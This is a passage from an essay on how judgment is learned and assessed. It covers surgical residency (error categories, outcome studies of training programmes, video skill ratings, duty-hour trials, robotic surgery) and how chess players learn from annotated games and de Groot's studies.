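Without the requirement, people might stop filling in the forms. In *Exploring the Failed Implementation of an Entrustable Professional Activities-Based Curriculum for Pediatric Residency*, Moschinski-van Treel, Bosse and colleagues (2025) studied a German children's department that introduced EPAs for the first three years of training. The department gave everyone explanatory material, but the scheme failed. The study's title includes the remark "It's what we always asked for, and now nobody does it." A research mentor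 could fill in a similar form about who may check a surprising result alone, but she would be just as tempted to skip it on a busy day.

### The morbidity and mortality conference

Some patients suffer complications or die no matter how carefully supervisors hand over responsibility. Surgeons discuss these cases at a regular, often weekly, meeting called the morbidity and mortality conference. The conference grew partly out of the work of Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who campaigned in the early twentieth century for hospitals to follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked, and to ask why if it had not.

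A resident who was involved usually presents the case, describing what the team knew at each point, what it decided and what happened to the patient. Senior surgeons then question her. If a bile duct was injured, they might ask what she could see before the first clip went on, whether anyone had doubts and why the team didn't X-ray the ducts. They try to agree on what went wrong and what they would do next time.

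The conference lets residents learn from rare events they haven't experienced themselves. At the same assumed injury rate of 3 in 1,000, a resident who does 100 gallbladder operations has about a 74% chance of never injuring a bile duct, so she will probably have no injury of her own to learn from. A department that does 1,000 of these operations a year can expect about three injuries, and every resident can hear about all of them at the conference.

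Surgeons choose these cases because the patient did badly, so the decisions they review are a skewed sample. A surgeon who clips the duct without a clear view and happens to be right has made a serious mistake, but nobody will present the case. Another who did everything properly may have to defend herself because the patient bled. The audience also knows the outcome, so a warning sign that was one of twenty ambiguous details at the time can look obvious. The complication is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but its cause is often disputed, and the most senior people in the room tend to have the last word.

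### Which errors surgeons forgive

The sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months in the 1970s with two surgical teams at a teaching hospital he called Pacific. In *Forgive and Remember* (1979), he described how attending surgeons judged residents by their mistakes. They gave more weight to the kind of error than to how badly it hurt the patient.

A resident makes a technical error when she works conscientiously but her skill falls short, for example when a stitch gives way. Attending surgeons expected such errors from beginners. They forgave a resident who reported the error quickly, helped to fix it and didn't keep repeating it. They also remembered the error and watched her more closely the next time. If she kept making the same error, they began to doubt that she was trying.

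A judgmental error is a wrong choice of treatment, such as operating on someone too ill to survive it or waiting too long to operate. Attending surgeons at Pacific made most of these errors because they made the important decisions. They often took the blame publicly at the conference, even when a resident had contributed, which Bosk called putting on the hair shirt. Residents could see that an excellent surgeon makes serious mistakes and should admit them. Bosk also noticed that confessing could strengthen a surgeon's authority, since only someone secure in his position could confess so openly.

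Attending surgeons treated normative errors most harshly. These were failures in the basic duties of a resident, who might hide a complication, claim to have examined a patient she hadn't seen, or fail to answer a call. The main rule was not to surprise the attending surgeon. A normative error could end a career at Pacific even if the patient came to no harm, whereas a technical error that hurt someone might not.

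Treating concealment more severely than clumsiness makes sense if the purpose is to decide whom to trust, though it can seem backwards if the purpose is to punish harm. An attending surgeon who goes home for the night relies on what the resident tells him by phone. He can stand closer and help a resident with clumsy hands, but if she conceals a patient's fever, he doesn't know there is a mistake to correct. Graduated responsibility depends on trainees reporting their own failures, and they are unlikely to do so if supervisors punish every failure alike.

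Bosk watched two teams at one elite hospital half a century ago, so the exact penalties may differ elsewhere. His categories are also open to abuse, because the attending surgeon decides which kind of error a resident has made and can call an honest slip a failure of character if he dislikes her.

Bosk called a further class of errors quasi-normative. A resident makes one by breaking a particular attending surgeon's own rule. One attending might insist on a way of closing wounds that a colleague never uses, and treat any departure from it as a sign of bad character. Residents had to learn and follow each attending's rules while they worked for him, but they changed teams every few months and could see that patients recovered under different attendings' rules. The physicists in Glasgow had only Checkhov to copy, and found it much harder to tell which of his habits mattered.

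## Does surgical residency produce sound judgment?

Attending surgeons decide how far to trust a resident by watching her work. They rarely find out how her patients fare ten years later, and for a long time researchers hardly ever checked. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (2012) covered 97 studies, and only one compared doctors' results in practice by where they had trained.

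### Where the doctor trained

That one study was about obstetricians, whose residency lasts four years. Asch (2009) describes it in *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors*. He and his colleagues linked the records of 4.9 million hospital births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007 to 4,124 obstetricians from 107 residency programmes. For each programme, they worked out how often its graduates' patients had a major complication, such as severe tearing, heavy bleeding or an infection. They adjusted for the mother's health and insurance and the doctor's years of experience, among other things.

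Women had a major complication in 10.3% of births if their obstetrician had trained in the best fifth of residency programmes, and in 13.6% if their obstetrician had trained in the worst fifth. The difference is about one extra complication in every 30 births.

Sorting programmes by their results and then comparing the top with the bottom will show some gap even if training makes no difference. Luck with individual patients can't explain much of this gap, because programmes averaged about 46,000 births each. Programmes whose graduates did well on one complication also tended to do well on the others. But an average programme contributed only 39 doctors, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have changed its rank.

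Selection is a bigger worry, as it was with the Nobel laureates' students. The best programmes may have admitted the most able doctors. Asch and his colleagues had scores from medical licensing exams, which doctors usually take near the start of residency, for 74% of the obstetricians. Adjusting for the scores hardly changed the rankings, so the best programmes weren't just admitting people who were good at exams. But a doctor's exam results may be a poor guide to how well she'll deliver babies, as Asch acknowledges. Graduates of the best programmes may also get jobs at better hospitals, where the nurses and anaesthetists prevent some complications.

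Differences between obstetricians persist, whatever their source. In *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill*, Epstein, Nicholson and Asch (2013) followed 1,864 obstetricians in the same two states from their first year of practice. Their complication rates fell by an average of 0.18 percentage points a year. At that rate, an obstetrician would improve by less than two points in a decade, well short of the 3.3-point gap between the best and worst programmes. The quarter of doctors with the best first-year results were still ahead of the worst quarter 15 years later, although the gap had narrowed. Epstein and colleagues use first-year results as a proxy for innate ability, but these results also reflect training, because the first year of practice comes straight after four years of residency.

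The gap seems to be smaller in general surgery. Bansal and colleagues (2016) did a similar analysis of about 231,000 patients and 454 general surgeons from 73 programmes, again in Florida and New York. Complication rates were 9.7% for graduates of the best third of programmes and 10.8% for those of the worst third. Comparing thirds instead of fifths makes the gap look smaller, but not by enough to explain the difference from obstetrics.

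More specialised surgeons are harder to compare. *Variations in Outcomes of Surgical Oncology Fellowship Graduates Performing Hepatopancreatic Surgery* covers 609 cancer surgeons who operated on the liver and pancreas, and reports marked differences in outcomes according to where they had done their fellowship (optional training after residency). But graduates of 15 of the 42 fellowship programmes did 92% of the operations, and the other 27 programmes averaged about 29 operations each. The small programmes' results mean little because chance affects them so much. Serious complications followed 14.8% of all the operations, and a programme with that underlying rate would still show 7% or less, or 24% or more, about 30% of the time if its graduates did only 29 operations.

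Complication rates also don't measure the quality of some of the most important decisions. An unnecessary caesarean or gallbladder operation looks like a success if the patient recovers well. The evidence suggests that training programmes differ in how safe their graduates are, probably in part because of the training itself, but it is much weaker evidence about graduates' judgment.

### What surgeons can see on a video

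A supervisor who relies on watching residents has to be able to recognise good work. *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) tested whether surgeons can. Twenty surgeons in Michigan each sent in one video of themselves performing a laparoscopic gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know whose video they were watching, rated the technique from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients.

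The average ratings ran from 2.6 to 4.8. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications in 14.5% of cases, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. They were also about five times as likely to die (0.26% against 0.05%), and their operations took 137 minutes instead of 98. Each surgeon picked his own video, so presumably few sent in their worst work, but other surgeons still saw large differences.

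Each quarter contained only five surgeons, and the better ones may also have had better teams. The method is more reliable than the assessment most trainees get, because a resident or junior researcher often depends on one person's opinion. Averaging ten ratings cuts the error to about a third of a single rater's if the raters' errors are independent.

Later work found limits to what the ratings could predict. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* reports that surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass did not predict how their patients did after another operation for obesity, sleeve gastrectomy. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top quarter of surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* found that even ratings based on videos of the sleeve operation itself didn't correlate with overall complications, though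 patients of the top-rated surgeons bled less often and were less likely to need another operation. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* reports that gastric bypass patients had lost about the same amount of weight after a year whether or not their surgeon was highly rated.

The link also appears outside obesity surgery. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, a systematic review, includes a study of 171 bowel operations in which 25% of patients had complications if their surgeon's videos fell below a pass mark, compared with 8.7% if they didn't. Surgeons can probably tell from a video whether a colleague's technique in that operation is likely to cause complications in the next few weeks. But the video starts after the surgeon has decided to operate, so the raters can't see whether she chose the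 right patient.

Supervisors watch a resident for years, in and out of the operating room, so their opinion ought to cover more. Since 2013, American residency programmes have had to rate every trainee on scales called Milestones, which include patient care, medical knowledge and communication. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) matched ratings from six months before graduation with the early results of 327 vascular surgeons in 4,213 repairs of aneurysms (dangerous bulges) in the body's main artery.

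In programmes where ratings averaged a low 3.5 out of 5, surgeons rated one point higher than their classmates had half the odds of a major complication (confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.26 to 0.95). In programmes that averaged 4, which is about typical, the ratings predicted almost nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest that the stricter programmes may have been more careful to use the whole scale. That is plausible, since ratings can't distinguish between trainees if nearly all of them get a 4.

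There may also have been too little data to reveal a link elsewhere. The median surgeon had done only eight repairs. With a major complication rate of 9.5%, about 45% of surgeons with eight repairs would have no major complications by chance alone. But the only earlier study of this kind, which covered general surgeons, also found no link. So the evidence that ten strangers can judge a surgeon's technique is stronger than the evidence that her own supervisors can predict how she'll do on her own.

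### Slowing down

An experienced surgeon does much of an operation without thinking hard about each movement. Carol-anne Moulton, a surgeon in Toronto, and her colleagues argued in *Slowing down when you should* (2007) that judgment includes knowing when to stop working that way and pay close attention. This gives supervisors something more specific to look for than "good judgment".

For *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), Moulton's group interviewed 28 surgeons at four teaching hospitals and distinguished moments that a surgeon plans for from moments that surprise her. Before a thyroid operation, she knows she'll have to take care when tying off certain blood vessels. She may not know that a tumour is stuck to the surrounding tissue until she reaches it. A supervisor can list the planned moments and teach them from a book. To respond to the surprises, a resident has to notice that the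 operation has stopped being routine.

The researchers also spent 147 hours watching five surgeons perform 29 operations on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (Moulton and Regehr, 2010) describes a range of reactions. At one extreme, the surgeon stops operating, perhaps to look at a scan again or ask a colleague. At the other, she deals with a small problem while carrying on. In between, she may ask people to be quiet, or drop out of a conversation without telling anyone why (Patient Safety Solutions, *Slowing Down in the OR*, 2010). A resident who is chatting with her could learn something from her silence if he noticed it.

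Moulton and Regehr call it "drifting" when a surgeon should switch to careful attention but doesn't. Surgeons find their own drifting hard to correct because the operation feels as if it is going normally. Nanda describes much the same problem when warning that too little scepticism just feels like doing research.

The researchers chose surgeons known for excellent judgment. They didn't compare these surgeons with others who had a poor reputation, or test whether the ones who slowed down more readily had fewer complications. It makes sense that noticing trouble early would protect patients, but interviews with admired surgeons can't show how much.

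To test whether experts notice the same trouble, St-Martin, a student in Moulton's laboratory, showed edited videos of gallbladder operations to ten surgeons who had each done more than 250 such operations. The surgeons said aloud what they were thinking, and he picked out the moments when they became concerned. He hoped that they would largely agree, so that educators could use the shared moments to teach and test residents. They agreed strongly about some moments but varied considerably overall, and he concluded that there might be no "gold standard" of judgment.

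That conclusion may be too pessimistic. The surgeons couldn't feel the tissue, and two equally safe surgeons could worry at different times because they would operate differently. Some of them may also have been wrong. Agreement between experts can't show which ones were, but a researcher could show them operations that ended well and badly, and see whose concerns came true. Until someone does this, a resident who learns when to worry from one attending surgeon may be learning that surgeon's temperament along with his judgment.

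The attending surgeon also has to decide who operates at these moments. *Operating from the Other Side of the Table*, another paper from Moulton's group, describes how he negotiates with the trainee over who has the instruments while trying to stay in control of the operation. He has good reason to take over at the most dangerous point. But if he always does, or always warns her that it's coming, she may finish residency without ever having to notice it herself.

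### Are residents ready when they finish?

George and colleagues (2017), in *Readiness of US General Surgery Residents for Independent Practice*, asked attending surgeons to rate residents immediately after operating with them. Across 14 programmes, 444 attending surgeons rated 536 residents on 10,130 operations. For core general surgery operations, they judged first-year residents ready for practice in 12.3% of cases and final-year residents in 77.1%.

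The final-year figure includes residents with months of training left, so the researchers also estimated how residents would do in their last week. A typical resident had an estimated 90.5% chance of being rated competent at an average core operation on an average patient. That fell to 84.6% for more complex patients and below 80% for more difficult operations. *Surgical Trainee Performance and Alignment with Surgical Program Director Expectations* used a larger set of ratings, covering 1,861 residents. The probability that a graduating resident was ready for independent practice ranged from 59% to 99% depending on the operation, so calling a resident ready means little without naming the operation.

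Residents sound less sure of themselves. Jensen, Anand and colleagues cite a national survey in which only 7.7% of 1,145 graduating residents felt able to perform every one of ten common operations. This is far below George's 90.5%, partly because it counts only residents who felt ready for all ten. If residents had a 90% chance of feeling ready for each operation, independently of the others, only 35% would feel ready for all ten. On the same assumption, 7.7% would correspond to about 77% for each operation. That's still lower than the attending surgeons' ratings, though residents can doubt themselves and still be prepared.

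Many surgeons blame residents' lack of readiness on a loss of autonomy. *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology* cites a 44% fall in the number of operations that urology residents completed on their own, and a survey in which fellowship directors considered 66% of new fellows unprepared to operate unsupervised for half an hour. But the American College of Surgeons notes that George and colleagues were speculating when they attributed the lack of readiness to a lack of autonomy. The causation could also run the other way, because attending surgeons give less freedom to residents who aren't ready for it.

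It is also hard to tell whether giving residents more freedom would harm patients. *Examining the Applicability of Surgical Coaching Rules for Resident Autonomy* compares 2,000 operations at a remote hospital. When residents operated largely by themselves, no patient died and fewer had wound complications than when an attending surgeon took part. But the attending surgeons' patients already had more illnesses. Such comparisons are difficult nearly everywhere because graduated responsibility means giving residents the easier cases.

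### Changing the hours

MDedge quotes George as saying that the 20,000 hours of a surgical residency "should be enough to train a general surgeon to competence", if educators can work out how. American residents worked even longer before 2003, when their hours were limited to 80 a week. Stricter rules on the length of shifts followed in 2011. Some surgeons feared that residents who had to leave in the middle of a case would never learn to take responsibility for a patient.

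The FIRST trial, which Bilimoria and colleagues published in 2016, is one of the few large randomised experiments on surgical training. They assigned 117 general surgery programmes to either the existing duty-hour rules or more flexible ones for the 2014–15 academic year. All the programmes kept the weekly 80-hour limit, but those in the flexible group could ignore the rules on shift length and rest between shifts.

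The rate of death or serious complications was 9.1% in the flexible group and 9.0% in the other. Residents in the flexible group were about half as likely to report leaving during an operation (7.0% against 13.2%), and less likely to report handing over a patient with an active problem (32.0% against 46.3%). The two groups were about equally satisfied with their education overall, but more residents in the flexible group said their schedule cut into their time with family and friends.

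Flexible shifts let residents see more of their cases through to the end. This ought to help them learn, because a resident who goes home halfway through an operation may never see how an early decision turned out. But the trial lasted one year and measured patient outcomes while attending surgeons were still supervising the residents, so it couldn't show whether either group became better surgeons. It also didn't test whether 80 hours is the right limit, since both groups could work the same total hours.

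### When the surgeon no longer needs a second pair of hands

A resident can spend 80 hours a week in the hospital and still not get to operate. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, described how this happens in *Shadow Learning* (2019). He observed open and robotic surgery at five hospitals for two years and used interviews about surgical training at 13 leading teaching hospitals.

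In open surgery, the attending surgeon needs someone to hold tissue aside and suction blood. The resident is useful from the first day, and since she already has her hands in the wound, he can easily let her do a little more each time. In robotic surgery, the attending surgeon controls the camera and several instruments from a console, so he can do nearly all of the operation himself. Letting the resident take the controls slows him down and brings him no benefit, and if she hesitates, he can take them back at once. Many of the residents Beane studied spent most of their robotic operations watching.

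More recent measurements are consistent with this. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* used data from the robot and found that senior trainees did 15% to 23% of the operation, depending on the measure. Junior trainees did hardly anything, even in simple steps. In joint replacement, *Impact of robotic total hip and knee arthroplasty* found that only 44.4% of trainees with robotic training said they were getting more autonomy over time.

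A minority of the residents in Beane's study did become good at robotic surgery. They did it through what he calls shadow learning, which their hospitals discouraged or chose to ignore. They specialised in robotics early, when they were supposed to be getting general training. They rehearsed for hours on simulators and with videos of operations, although their teachers valued practice on real patients. They also found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, for example when an attending surgeon was content to leave the room.

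Once these residents had some skill, attending surgeons gave them more time at the console, and they pulled further ahead. Everyone else could finish residency with a formal qualification and very little practice. But the successful residents had neglected other parts of surgery, and some of their practice put patients at more risk than proper supervision would have. Beane observed and interviewed people but did not follow the graduates' patients, so he can't say how much worse the other residents were. His explanation is still convincing because he watched the same hospitals train residents in open surgery, where the usual method still worked.

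Residents at these hospitals had learned by doing work that the surgeon needed from them. With the robot, the surgeon no longer needed that work, and residents lost much of their training even though nobody had decided to stop teaching them. AI agents that take over a junior researcher's tasks could have a similar effect.

### Tutors that measure

If attending surgeons have less reason to hand over the controls, residents might get some of their practice from a simulator that also teaches them. At McGill University in Montreal, Fazlollahi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 medical students to three groups to practise removing a simulated brain tumour in one session. One group got feedback from an AI system, which compared measurements such as the force of their instruments with those of experts. Another got remote instruction from a human expert, and the third got no feedback. The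 students taught by the AI system finished with higher scores than those taught by the expert.

The researchers used the AI system's own measure of expertise as a main outcome, which gave its students an advantage because its feedback had shown them exactly what they would be marked on. When Fazlollahi and colleagues (2023) later looked at other measurements, they found that the AI-taught students had become safer but, as an unintended effect, moved more slowly and removed the tumour less efficiently than students who'd had no feedback. A human instructor would probably have noticed a student becoming too cautious, even without being asked to look for it.

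A follow-up by Giglio and colleagues (2025) suggests that AI tutors and human instructors work better together. They randomly assigned 87 medical students to a newer AI tutor that gave spoken advice during the task, a human instructor who repeated the AI tutor's words, or an instructor who saw the AI's assessment and gave advice in his own way. Students in the last group did better than those who had only the AI tutor. The AI was good at detecting errors, and the instructor seems to have been better at working out what each student needed to hear.

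The students were beginners in short sessions on a simulator, so the trials can't show whether they would operate better on patients. The trials do suggest that software can take over part of an instructor's job where a computer can measure good performance within seconds, as it can with force or bleeding. Every simulated patient had a tumour that needed to be removed, so none of the students had to decide whether to operate.

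## How do chess players learn from annotated games?

Tournament chess players write down all their moves, so the record of a game, unlike a video of an operation, includes every decision. An annotated game adds written comments on why the players made their moves, what else they could have done and where they went wrong.

A player can learn from these comments without meeting the person who wrote them. In 1925, some of the world's best players played in a tournament in Moscow. Mikhail Botvinnik, a future world champion, was 14. He recalls in *Achieving the Aim* that he had to go to school, so he studied the games from the newspapers.

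### What an annotator adds to the moves

Exeter Chess Club has published an annotated win by Botvinnik in which each side has a bishop that moves on the light squares. White's bishop stands on d5, near the middle of the board, with white pawns on light squares on either side of it. The annotator writes that Black's bishop, back on its starting square, c8, is the one with no scope, although beginners learn to call a bishop like White's "bad" because its own pawns get in its way. He also points out that Black's pawn on the b-file, the second column from White's left, is weak. No other black pawn can protect it, and White has no pawn on that file to stop a rook from attacking it from the front.

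White plans to attack the weak pawn with his queen from a7. The annotator adds that White has to start at once, before Black stops him by putting a bishop on d7, where it would guard a4, the square where the queen turns on its way to a7. The American author Jeremy Silman has written a long discussion of planning based on this one queen move.

Botvinnik, playing White, gets his queen to a7, brings a rook to the b-file and pushes his a-pawn to a5. The annotator comments, "Undermining the pawns." Black's b-pawn had been protecting the pawn on c5. When it captures on a5, it can no longer do so, and two moves later Botvinnik's queen takes the c5 pawn.

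On move 38, White puts a rook on a8, where Black's queen can take it. The annotator calls the queen "over-worked" because it has to protect a rook and a bishop while under attack itself. Black gives up his queen for a rook and a bishop, and resigns three moves later. The annotator also gives an alternative in which Black moves the queen away, but White then swaps rooks and attacks a bishop and two pawns at once, which is hopeless for Black. The annotator doesn't say where in this stretch Black first went wrong, though annotators often try to find the losing mistake.

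A chess engine, a program that searches enormous numbers of continuations, would score the position before White's queen move. Suppose the score is +1.5, meaning White's advantage is worth about a pawn and a half. If a student suggests a different move and the score drops to +0.3, she knows her move is worse, but she doesn't know that it gives Black time to play his bishop to d7. The score won't help her in her next game, where the position will be different. She can play through the engine's preferred line to look for why her move is worse, but she has to find the reason herself.

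An annotator gives the reader a reason that she can try out in other games. The annotator may be wrong, though, and a chess engine is much better at detecting that than most readers are.

### Covering the moves

A reader can play through an annotated game in ten minutes and remember very little of it, so many players cover the moves with a card. At each turn, the student decides what she would play, writes down why and what reply she expects, and then uncovers the move actually played and reads the comment. *Tips for applying effective chess training techniques* (2020) recommends a similar exercise, in which the student compares her written thoughts with the annotator's at the end of the game.

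A student who guesses a master's move may choose a different one that is just as good, so she has to find out what each would have led to. De Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt (2007), in *The effect of self-explanation and prediction on the development of principled understanding*, compared novices who explained moves to themselves with others who predicted moves or just watched. Those who explained the moves were better at checkmating the black king in a later test, while those who predicted did no better than those who watched. A tournament player might get more out of predicting, since she already knows what a good reason looks like, but the experiment suggests that counting correct guesses may be of little use on its own.

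### Annotating one's own games

Unlike an outside annotator, a player knows what she was thinking during her own games. In excerpts collected in *The Player's Laboratory* (2009), the Soviet grandmaster Suetin wrote that a player should not only find her mistakes but also honestly reconstruct her thinking and look for the psychological cause of each mistake. For example, she may have missed a reply because she was short of time, or because she stopped looking once she had found a move she liked.

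*Critical Self-Analysis of Games*, a post by snits, describes the trainer Shereshevsky's procedure for annotating one's own games. The player goes through the game slowly and picks out the debatable moments. She then starts writing comments, stopping whenever she reaches a position she can't judge to analyse it and write down the analysis before moving on. She also watches for points where the assessment of the position changes. If an equal position has become better for her, she should look for her opponent's mistake as eagerly as she would look for her own.

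This last instruction makes sense in chess because neither player can turn a truly equal position into a winning one by good play alone. If one player is now winning, the other must have made a mistake. A surgeon who reviews a complication can't assume that someone made a mistake, because a patient may get worse even when nobody did anything wrong.

Players usually analyze a game themselves before consulting an engine, because seeing the engine's move first would keep them from learning whether they could have found it. Say Chess' *The Botvinnik Method For Chess Improvement* suggests that Gukesh, an Indian grandmaster, developed stronger analytical skills because he has relied less on engines than many of his rivals. That's plausible, but one very talented player is weak evidence for it.

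### Letting other people find the mistakes

In the foreword to *One Hundred Selected Games* (1960), quoted by Say Chess, Botvinnik wrote that notes made a few hours after a game were harmful and did not count as annotations. He advised players to publish their analysis, because other people would then criticize it and expecting criticism would keep the players careful. According to Gserper, in *How To Analyze Your Own Games*, Botvinnik had given the same advice in a book about a Soviet championship that he won without losing a game. Gserper adds that players no longer have to publish to get criticism. An engine can now find many of the errors that Botvinnik needed readers to find.

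Writing for other people may also help a player notice what she knows. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot (1978) observed that a player can use a method without being able to describe it, since nobody has to justify a move in words. He thought such experience tends to become explicit knowledge when a player has to explain it, for instance by teaching or writing a chess column.

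Zurability's *The Patriarch* quotes the Dutch grandmaster Jan Timman, who followed Botvinnik's advice and thought it might have been decisive in his rise to the top of world chess. But players who analysed just as deeply and never rose far are less likely to have published memoirs.

Published annotations aren't always honest either. *Vassily Smyslov (1921-2010)* criticizes the former world champion for admitting to a mistake barely a handful of times in his *125 Selected Games*. He also suggested few improvements for his opponents, so his victories look inevitable. A student who reads such a book learns what good moves look like but not how easily a strong player goes wrong. Exeter Chess Club's *The Improving Annotator* quotes a harsher view, that most published commentaries are "superficial and sometimes just awful".

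### Botvinnik's school and Dvoretsky's positions

Botvinnik also ran a school, whose pupils included the future world champions Anatoly Karpov, Garry Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik. Kasparov, quoted by Say Chess, recalls sessions of seven to ten days. Each pupil had to show four games, typically two wins, a draw and a loss. Botvinnik insisted on at least one loss and encouraged the other pupils to comment. Unlike surgeons at a morbidity and mortality conference, the pupils also analysed successes, which could contain mistakes that the opponent had failed to punish.

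The school taught Botvinnik's preferences along with his methods. When Kasparov moved too quickly, Botvinnik warned him that he could become another Bent Larsen or Mark Taimanov. Kasparov was puzzled at first, because both were among the best players in the world. He later understood that Botvinnik objected to Larsen's unorthodox style and to Taimanov's second career as a pianist. Bosk's attending surgeons were just as attached to their personal rules, but Kasparov could check Botvinnik's opinion of Larsen against Larsen's results.

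Mark Dvoretsky, a Moscow trainer, became famous for his collection of training positions. Chess Master School's *Best Chess Teacher* quotes him saying that his notebook contained over a thousand selected studies, which are composed positions with a hidden solution. He and his former pupil, the grandmaster Artur Yusupov, ran a school for promising teenagers from 1990 to 1992, and Chess Mail lists five books based on their work there.

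A collection like Dvoretsky's can give a student a lot of practice at decisions that seldom come up. If a certain kind of endgame occurs once in 50 games, a player with 60 serious games a year will face it about once a year. A trainer can show her ten examples in an afternoon. *Tips for applying effective chess training techniques* describes an endgame exercise of Dvoretsky's in which the student thinks about a position for a few minutes and then plays it out against a coach, a sparring partner or an engine. She has to follow through on a promising move against an opponent who is trying to refute it.

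The drawback of selected positions is that the student knows someone selected them, so she looks harder than she would in a game, where nobody tells her which move to spend twenty minutes on. Covering up the moves of a whole game is better practice in this respect, because most of the moves are routine and she has to notice the ones that aren't.

According to ChessCafe, Dvoretsky became famous in Russia for producing a whole line of strong pupils, when many other trainers there had produced only one. This is better evidence that his coaching worked than a single success would be, but talented players would also have sought him out. How much coaching adds is a separate question from what players learn when they study.

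### What strong players see

Between 1938 and 1943, de Groot showed players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to choose a move while thinking aloud. His subjects included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. For one position, he compared five grandmasters with five experts (strong players below master level). Four of the grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, while none of the experts did.

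The grandmasters looked only slightly further ahead than the experts, with their deepest lines averaging 6.8 half-moves (moves by one player) compared with 6.6. They considered slightly more first moves, 4.2 against 3.4, and took 9.6 minutes instead of 12.8. De Groot concluded that a master recognises more quickly than an expert what the position is about and calculates the lines that matter, without necessarily calculating deeper.

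De Groot tested too few players to rule out a real difference in search depth. The spread of his results implies a 95% confidence interval from about four half-moves in the experts' favour to about four in the grandmasters'. *Expertise in complex decision making*, a replication with 22 players and two positions, found that grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players. Both groups were also much faster than players in the earlier studies. So strong players seem to have an advantage in calculation, although de Groot was probably right that it isn't their main one.

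In 1944, de Groot tested what players could take in at a glance. Four people saw positions from master games for 2 to 15 seconds and then reconstructed them from memory. Euwe averaged 93% over 14 positions, de Groot himself 91%, an expert 70% and a weaker player 53%.

In one position, de Groot had a better memory of what the pieces could do than of where they stood. His wife, who was running the experiment, had mistakenly put a pawn where a black bishop belonged. After seven seconds, de Groot was sure that something was missing. He remembered that Black seemed ready to castle and that only one piece was attacking his central pawn, and he used these facts to rule out one square after another for the bishop.

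### Real and random positions

To test whether chess masters simply have good memories, Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner both real positions and boards with the same pieces placed at random. After seeing real positions with about 25 pieces for five seconds, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On the random boards, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

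Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembered groups of pieces, which they called chunks, rather than single pieces. They treated a pause of more than two seconds between placing two pieces as the boundary between chunks. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types: chains of pawns, the usual formation around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of the same colour. He recognised four of the nine games used in an extra test, but his recall was hardly better for those (83% against 79%). He therefore relied more on patterns common to many games than on his memory of particular ones.

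Chase and Simon predicted that the master would recall larger chunks than the beginner but no more of them, assuming that everyone has the same limited short-term memory. But in middle-game positions, the master recalled 7.7 chunks on average, compared with 5.3 for the beginner. Chase and Simon suggested that he might combine chunks into bigger structures, or fill gaps by working out where a piece ought to be. They also cite de Groot's finding that people could score over 44% just by setting up a typical position from master games, so some apparent recall may be good guessing.

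Later research has also corrected the result for random boards. Across many experiments, stronger players recall somewhat more even from these, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Masters recall a normal position less well when it is mirrored, which suggests that they know patterns in particular places on the board. Their knowledge may therefore be quite specific to chess.

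Neither kind of memory test shows whether someone can choose a good move, because long practice could improve a player's recall and her judgment separately. In Botvinnik's game, a master would probably notice the weak b-pawn at a glance, but he would still have to calculate whether the queen could reach a7 in time. Psychologists still disagree about how much of chess skill is recognition. Some point out that Kasparov played only slightly worse when he faced four to eight strong opponents at once, with much less time to calculate. But even in those games he had some time to check the moves he found by recognition.

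Planning is harder to study than recall. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's summary of de Groot's account, players choosing a move get their bearings, try out some variations, investigate one or two moves more deeply, and then check the argument for their favourite. De Groot noticed that players often return to a move and examine it further, sometimes with a new aim. His experiments don't show how players learn this process.

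They do suggest where intuition comes from. De Groot described a range of cases. Sometimes a player knows exactly which move theory recommends. Sometimes she knows that a method tends to work but can't say which features of the position made her think of it. In other cases she doesn't realise that experience is guiding her at all. One of his experts explained a choice by saying that he occasionally felt like playing "such a move in such a position". De Groot thought players learn all of this, often through rules. A player learns to occupy the centre with pawns, then discovers that pawns too far forward become targets, and eventually develops a feel for which rule applies. An annotator who says that a "bad" bishop is fine in a particular position is helping her with the second step, learning the exceptions to a rule.

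### Why this works in chess

Chess players can learn from strangers' games largely because the list of moves is a complete record, from which anyone can reconstruct every position exactly. Nothing else affects whether a move is good, although the clock and the opponent's nerves affect whether it works. The physicists who tried to copy the TEA laser had no complete record to work from.

A game's moves don't show why they were played, so the annotator has to add the reasons, usually after he knows who won. De Groot thought three or four records of a player thinking aloud would reveal as much about the player's style as twenty games. This is a good argument for writing down one's thoughts before seeing the answer, as the student with the card does.

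The rules are also fixed, so a comment on a game from 1925 can still be useful to a player today. And the result of each game is a clear measure of success. De Groot contrasted chess players with family doctors, who also differ in skill but can't easily find out who is better. He thought the "irrefutable argument of victory" gives a chess player continual, reliable information about her strengths and weaknesses.

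A player can't tell from the result of a game which of her forty moves were mistakes. If she lost, at least one was, but she may also have made several in a game she won. She finds them by going back to a position, trying another move and seeing whether she or anyone else can refute it. A surgeon can't go back to an earlier point in an operation and try something different on the same patient.

De Groot compared chess with research. He imagined a researcher who wants to make a material more durable. She tries a favourite method on a small scale, switches to another when it fails, and later returns to the first and tests it more thoroughly. This resembles a player choosing between two moves, but De Groot chose an example in which the researcher can measure durability after every attempt and so can tell which of her ideas worked.

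## Does coaching make chess players stronger?

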